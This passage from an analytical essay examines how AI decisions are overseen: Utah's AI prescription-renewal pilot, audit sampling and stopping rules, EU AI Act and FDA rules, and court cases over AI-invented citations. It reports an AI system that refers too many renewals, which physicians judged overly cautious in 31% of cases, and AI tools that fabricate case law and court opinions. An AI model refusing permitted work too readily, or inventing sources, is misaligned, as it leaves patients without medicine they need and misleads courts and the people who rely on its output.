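The proposal describes routine renewals as lower-risk, but the list includes apixaban, rivaroxaban and flecainide. The first two prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. Flecainide treats irregular heartbeats and can be dangerous for some heart patients. A renewal is also only partly reversible, because a pharmacist can cancel the rest of a 90-day supply but can't undo the doses the patient has already taken. Refusing a renewal is also risky if the patient then runs out of medicine, so a system that abstains too readily isn't necessarily safe.

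In the first phase of Doctronic's Utah pilot, which covers 250 patients, physicians check every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every decision afterwards. After that, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second phase as a 10% sample. If the plan has changed this way, the state has dropped the stage in which physicians would have seen every decision the system made alone.

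Doctronic's own physicians conducted the reviews behind the first five months' results. Of every 100 requests, the system recommended renewing 72 and referred 28 to a physician. Fierce Healthcare reports that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. A second physician reviewed these cases and mostly agreed with the system's recommendation. At least one of the two physicians considered renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 3%, or about 2 in every 100 requests, the system would have renewed a prescription against the judgement of both. Physicians also considered 31% of the referrals, or about 9 in every 100 requests, overly cautious.

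The 97% agreement rate is less reassuring than it sounds. The second physician seems to have seen only the renewals to which the first had objected, so the second review could only raise the rate. Both physicians also judged the renewals from information the system had gathered, so they might have no way to notice if it failed to ask about a new symptom. In a fairer test, another clinician would interview a random sample of the patients without seeing the system's answer.

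The state has reported no serious harm so far, but this is weak evidence of safety. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, states that the disagreements carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. It also states that outside testers found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse and that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase. Even if there were no serious errors in 250 patients, the true rate could still be about 1.2%, and the physicians' review would have prevented some of the harm anyway.

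The agreement lists the measures for each phase, including how often the system agrees with physicians, but its review plan sets no passing scores and specifies no result that would send the system back a phase. The state can still end the agreement at any time and for any reason. A second pilot, with a company called Legion, has clearer conditions. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fail the first condition.

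Chance still has a large effect on whether a system passes a test of 250 requests. To exceed 98% agreement, it can disagree on at most four. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass about 13% of the time, and one with a true rate of 99% would fail about 11% of the time.

Rewarding agreement is also risky. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians in the Doctronic pilot agreed with the system about as often as with each other. If two careful physicians agree on only 91% of renewals, even an excellent system will struggle to reach 98% agreement unless the reviewers approve whatever it recommends. A pilot that uses such a pass mark should therefore also plant errors for reviewers to catch, or have them record their own decisions before seeing the system's.

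In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension and complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. In reply, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal. That addressed the immediate worry, but not what would happen once that review ended. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, objected that such pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

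Reviewers miss many errors, so continuous review isn't necessarily safe. Reviewing a sample can be enough if the sample is large, random and independent of the company. Independence was the weakest part of the original design, but the state has since started an outside evaluation. It has also removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

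Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that Utah announced in October. One lets Nolla Health's system write new prescriptions for acne, but only for eight creams and gels. Physicians check the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, the next 400 patients' every week, and then at least 10% every month. HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the medical board oversees the reviews. New prescriptions give the system more freedom than renewals do, but a bad reaction to an acne cream is usually mild and stops when the patient stops using it. On balance, this design looks safer than allowing renewals for a list of 192 drugs.

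### Auditing at random

Once a system acts without full review, the only direct way to measure its unflagged errors is to check a random sample of unflagged cases. Checking flagged cases shows how often they contain errors, but not how many errors the flags miss. Complaints can't replace this sampling, because a patient who gets a wrong dose may never learn of it. Doctronic's proposal includes having a language model automatically review every conversation, which may be useful, but the reviewing model can make the same errors as the first.

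Suppose a system makes 100,000 automated decisions with an error rate of 0.5%, so 500 are wrong. An audit of 400 random cases is expected to find 2 errors. The chance that it finds none is

(1 − 0.005)^400 ≈ 0.13,

or about 13%. A manager who took a clean audit as proof of a clean system would be mistaken about 500 decisions. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the audit would need about 600 cases.

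This calculation assumes that the auditors notice every error. If they notice only half, they can expect to find one, and the chance of finding none rises to about 37%. Auditors should therefore work from the original records and reach their own answer before they see the system's.

The number of cases audited matters far more than the percentage. An audit of 400 cases gives almost the same information about 10,000 decisions as about 100,000. At a clinic with 2,000 renewals a month, Utah's 5% minimum would cover only 100 cases. If the error rate were 0.5%, the audit would have about a 61% chance of finding no errors in a given month.

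An auditor can learn more from the same number of checks by sampling risky groups more heavily. Suppose the 100,000 decisions include 10,000 about children, and the error rate is 3.2% for children and 0.2% for adults. The overall rate is still 0.5%. A simple random audit of 400 decisions would include about 40 about children and find one or two errors among them. An audit of 200 decisions about children and 200 about adults would find about six errors among those about children. To estimate the overall rate, the auditor gives the adults' error rate a weight of 0.9 and the children's 0.1.

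A stopping rule specifies in advance what result will restore full review. For a monthly audit of 400 cases, the hospital might choose six errors:

| True error rate | Errors expected | Chance of six or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2 | about 2% |
| 1% | 4 | about 21% |
| 2% | 8 | about 81% |

The rule seldom stops a system that is performing as expected, and it would probably detect a fourfold increase within a month. It would often miss a doubling. A running total is better at detecting small, lasting increases. Each month, the auditor calculates

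S = max(0, previous S + errors found − 3),

where 3 lies between the two errors expected at the normal rate and the four expected at double that rate. Suppose that the total starts at zero, the hospital has chosen to stop at 6, and the next four audits find 4, 5, 4 and 5 errors. The total goes to 1, 3, 4 and then 6, so the system stops in the fourth month, although no single audit found six errors.

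For the most serious errors, the hospital shouldn't wait until it can estimate an error rate. One potentially fatal dose that got past every check is reason enough to stop using the system for that type of case until somebody understands what happened.

### Late results, new patients and new versions

An audit can find an error only if the auditor can tell what the right answer was. For some decisions, nobody will know for months or years, as with cancers that appear between screening rounds. If a system makes 100,000 decisions a month and gets 0.5% of them wrong, and outcomes take six months to appear, it will have made about 3,000 errors before the first results arrive. A hospital can limit the number of such errors by giving the system few cases until enough outcomes are known.

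In the meantime, the hospital can watch quicker signs of trouble, such as how often pharmacists query a renewal or patients come back early. Pharmacists may query fewer renewals because the system has improved, or because they have begun to trust it, so the hospital should check later whether the early signs predicted the outcomes. Some outcomes never appear. For example, a bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it normally refuses would repay a loan unless it accepts a few of them at random.

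Patients and equipment also change. Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026) warn in *TRIAGE* that a model can seem reliable on a hospital's past data and fail at another site or with another device. A model can also become unreliable within a single hospital. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because the arrival of COVID-19 patients had set off too many false alerts.

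A hospital can detect some of these changes without knowing the right answers. It can compare the patients' ages, the image formats and the share of rejected inputs with those in the silent trial. A sudden difference is a reason to audit more cases. But stable inputs don't prove that the answers are still right. If a new guideline halves the safe dose of a drug, the system's old answers become wrong even though the patients look the same as before.

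An update to the model can change its errors even if its average accuracy stays the same. Suppose the old and new versions each get 50 of 10,000 past cases wrong, but only 20 of these cases are the same. The new version then makes 30 errors that reviewers have not learned to expect. A hospital should keep a set of past cases for this comparison, insist on notice before the vendor changes the model, and run the new version silently alongside the old one before switching.

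Fixes need the same precautions as the original system. In late 2025, Austin's school district reported that Waymo's cars kept illegally passing stopped school buses after a software update that should have prevented it. In Utah, Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals because physicians had found some of its referrals too cautious. But the same physicians considered 69% of the referrals appropriate. Such a change would lead the system to approve renewals in a group of cases that the first phase never tested, so physicians should again review all of these renewals before they reach a pharmacy.

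Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, has warned of what she calls scope creep. According to TechTarget's summary of her argument, once an organisation has accepted a system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it faced at first. If ten drugs are added to an approved list, the existing error rate does not cover them, even though the change looks small. Each addition should start with its own silent trial and return to full review, while the drugs already on the list stay at their current stage.

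## What courts, regulators and professional rules require

A hospital that limits an AI system's use, introduces it in stages and audits it still has to meet its legal duties. A rule could require the system to flag its own errors, require a person to check its output, or require only that its overall performance be good enough. None of the main rules in the table requires a system to flag which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

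| Rule | Must the system flag its errors? | Must a person check the output? | Must overall performance be adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No | People must be able to oversee it, and two must confirm a biometric match | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | No | No | Yes, at an "appropriate" level |
| US rules for exempt decision support | No, but it should show gaps in the input | A clinician must be able to | No |
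| US rules for medical devices | Not in general | Depends on the device | Yes |
| Court rules on citations | No | Yes | No |

### The EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, including many used for hiring, credit scoring and medical diagnosis. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. A provider can meet these duties with a system that never expresses doubt.

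Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to review each output either. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person caught 34% of false matches, the catch rate of the dermatology physicians described earlier, and their misses were independent, 44% of false matches would still get past both.

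The AI Act's duty on automation bias is hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when an overseer is sufficiently aware of the bias. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning in the manual, but the hospital decides whether a reviewer gets four minutes or 40 seconds for each case. A hospital could show that its oversight works by planting errors and reporting how often reviewers catch them and how often they overturn the system's output, but Article 14 doesn't require either figure.

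The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and keep performing consistently. Providers must declare the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use, but the article sets no minimum. The providers of systems A and B from the earlier example could both declare 80% accuracy, although only B's confidence scores could help a reviewer find errors. The Commission has to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and other relevant measures. These might eventually include calibration and discrimination, but until then a buyer has to ask the provider for those results.

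Deployers' duties are closer to the practices in the previous sections. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must:

- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk;
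- report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the system's logs for at least six months.

The words "authority" and "support" in Article 26 matter most for reviewers. A hospital that assigns 300 outputs a day to someone who can properly check 100 would have trouble arguing that it had provided the necessary support. But the article doesn't specify a workload or require random audits of unflagged cases.

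None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect for some systems in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

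Many systems will stay exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A private clinic could therefore buy a diagnostic system in 2029 to which Articles 14, 15 and 26 don't apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives providers a reason to avoid significant improvements, or to describe them as minor.

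The Omnibus weakened the AI literacy duty, which already applied to all AI systems. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had adequate AI literacy, and now they only have to take measures to support it.

### Clinical software in the United States

The FDA treats software more leniently if a clinician can check the reasons for its advice. Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device in 2016, according to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the recommendation (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, even if a clinician could easily check its advice.

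A company with exempt software doesn't have to show the FDA how often its recommendations are wrong, but the FDA does recommend some disclosures. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the software or its labelling should state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the company developed and validated the algorithm. Another firm, Katten, adds that the software should present relevant facts about the patient, including what is unknown. The FDA's 2022 guidance gave missing, corrupted or unexpected data as examples of unknowns. This recommendation comes closest to requiring software to flag its own errors, but the software would only warn of problems such as a missing kidney test, not of a wrong conclusion drawn from complete records.

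Software previously had to offer a list of options to be exempt from device rules. Under its January 2026 guidance, the FDA won't enforce those rules against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation and meets the other criteria, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Developers therefore don't have to pad a list with poor options, but reviewers who see only one recommendation aren't reminded that there are alternatives and may be more likely to anchor on it.

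Time pressure counts against an exemption for clinical decision support software. The FDA considers that a clinician may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation when a decision is time-critical, as the law firm Covington explains in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The guidance doesn't define "time-critical". The National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is.

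This division of products is sensible because it requires more evidence about software that people are less able to correct. Its weakness is that it depends on what clinicians could do with the software, not on what they actually do. The physicians who used CORA could read its citations, yet they corrected only about a third of its errors. A hospital that buys exempt software should therefore assume that nobody has measured how well reviewers catch its mistakes, and measure this itself.

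Devices that work without a clinician's interpretation have to meet a performance standard instead. When the FDA authorised one such device, the retinal screening system IDx-DR, it also set conditions for later products of the same kind, including clinical performance data, a training programme for users and warnings about factors that affect image quality. The conditions don't require an estimate of how likely each result is to be wrong. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers of AI devices report results for subgroups of patients and confidence intervals for device performance. The intervals describe uncertainty about a device's average performance, which can be small even if the device doesn't indicate which patients' results are wrong.

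The FDA lets a device maker submit a "predetermined change control plan" for updates. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application. A significant change outside the plan needs a new review. The plan partly addresses scope creep, but a hospital still needs notice of each update.

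### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have a clearer duty to check than clinicians do, and checking is much easier for them because anyone can look up a case in a legal database to see whether it exists. The record of invented citations shows that some lawyers still don't check, even though they have the duty, the means and a strong personal reason to do so.

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. Two lawyers represented a man suing the airline Avianca over an injury. One used ChatGPT for research, and the other signed the resulting document without checking the citations. The document cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the two lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination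 Cases*. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the false citations instead of correcting them.

The English High Court dealt with two such cases together in *Ayinde* in June 2025. In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing dispute. In the other, a solicitor had relied on research by his own client, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The solicitor had not used AI himself, but the court held that lawyers must check such research against authoritative sources whoever produced it. It referred both lawyers to their regulators. It also concluded that guidance alone was not enough, and told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to make sure lawyers follow it.

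A barrister's tracker of AI hallucination cases in the UK reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). The next month, the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited an invented case to the High Court. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the report, which is quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer in an internet search, so lawyers may now encounter AI output without choosing to use an AI tool.

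US appeal courts reached similar decisions in 2026. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, summarises three of them:

- In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.
- In *Farris*, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a product made for lawyers. The Sixth Circuit warned that tools from trusted legal publishers can also produce errors.
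- In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined each of the lawyers $2,500 and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It instructed lawyers who discover such an error to tell the court and the other side immediately.

Judges can also fail to check AI output. In October 2026, the Fifth Circuit removed a federal judge from a case about Mississippi's restrictions on teaching diversity. His order had cited a non-existent decision, invented passages of legislation and attributed statements to fictitious people. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a law clerk had used an AI tool and that the judge's court called the errors "clerical". The Fifth Circuit did not accept that description and cancelled the judge's injunction.

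### What the count of cases leaves out

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions worldwide that deal with AI-generated falsehoods. According to Vaquill, it listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. The total was 206 in July 2025 (NPR, 2025).

That is more than a tenfold increase in 15 months, but it doesn't show that lawyers have become less careful, because more people now use AI to write court documents and nobody knows how many such documents there are. The database includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and a few in which AI use was alleged. It leaves out errors that nobody noticed or that a court ignored, and filings in which somebody checked and corrected the citations. People representing themselves account for 885 of the US entries, and only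 116 of the 587 entries that involve lawyers record a professional sanction.

The database probably also misses some kinds of error more than others. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 errors in which 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented a real case and 20% were false quotations. In the test of Colombian law described earlier, invented provisions made up only about 3% of the bad citations. The two results are not directly comparable, because the first covers mostly case law in real disputes and the second covers legislation in a test. But an opponent can detect an invented case by failing to find it, and has to read a real one to see that it was misrepresented, so courts may be missing many of the subtler errors.

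### Professional guidance

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, lets the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task, as Vaquill notes. It also requires managers of law firms to set clear policies on AI. This flexibility makes sense for a tool that summarises documents, but court filings allow little of it. A 2026 change to one US state's court rules requires filings to include verification that every authority exists and is cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The Fifth Circuit considered a special certificate for AI use but decided against it. Lawyers there must already vouch for what they sign, so a certificate would mostly have repeated an existing duty.

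Guidance for doctors also holds the individual responsible. The US Federation of State Medical Boards (2024) advises that a physician who chooses to use AI is responsible for responding appropriately to its recommendations, and that failing to apply human judgement to its output breaches professional duties. Britain's General Medical Council likewise tells doctors they remain responsible for decisions they make with AI. Neither body says how a doctor should check an answer, such as a prediction that a patient will return within 30 days, when there is nothing to compare it with.

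### Who is liable when a reviewer approves an error

Courts usually hold the person who signed a filing responsible for its errors. In *Mata*, for example, the lawyer who signed had not done the research but was fined along with the lawyer who had.

The law is less settled in medicine, where few courts have ruled on AI advice. Under ordinary US malpractice law, a patient has to show that the doctor fell below the accepted standard of care and that this caused the harm. A doctor who approves a wrong dose that any competent colleague would have questioned is probably liable, even if the software recommended it. The hospital may also be liable, either because it employs the doctor or because it chose or supervised the system badly. Suing the software's maker is often harder, partly because a legal doctrine lets manufacturers warn the doctor instead of the patient.

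The case for holding the maker of a diagnostic AI system liable is stronger when no clinician reviews the result. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, has argued that the creators of such systems should accept liability for wrong diagnoses when clinics use the systems as authorised.

European law will make it somewhat easier to hold makers liable. A revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products sold after 9 December 2026. If a defect and someone else's mistake, such as a reviewer's carelessness, together injure a patient, the maker still owes the patient full compensation. But the patient has to show that the product was defective, and one wrong answer from a system with a known and acceptable error rate may not be enough.

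Liability can also push reviewers towards agreeing with the system. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave mock jurors an invented case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had detected the bleed, and 50% did if the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who wants to avoid being sued therefore has a reason to follow the AI's positive findings, even doubtful ones, and less reason to look hard for what it missed.

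Some critics argue that the reviewer in such arrangements mainly serves to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She argues that people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. Green's objection to human oversight of government algorithms, described earlier, is similar.

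A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 partly fits this criticism, because the safety driver was at fault but Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention, but also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about their tendency to stop paying attention to a car that usually drives itself. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

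Defenders of individual responsibility reply that people have little reason to check if no individual is answerable. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, people who stood to lose money were somewhat less willing to accept wrong advice, which gives this argument some support. The court cases can't settle the question, because thousands of lawyers may check their citations for fear of a fine and would never appear in Charlotin's database. But the cases do show that personal liability doesn't reliably get lawyers to do even a check that takes a few minutes.

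I think the reply is right only where the reviewer has a practical way to find the error. The threat of punishment can make a lawyer check a database, but it can't help a doctor see an error that leaves no trace in the records. It may also make reviewers overturn too many correct answers, or approve whatever will look easiest to defend later.

A hospital can name an executive, rather than the reviewer, as the person answerable for the workload, the measured rate at which reviewers catch errors, and the decision to keep using the system. A pharmacist who has four minutes and a drug handbook to check a recommendation can fairly be held responsible for missing a tenfold overdose. But if the hospital gives that pharmacist 300 recommendations a day, the executive who approved the workload should answer for the errors the pharmacist misses.
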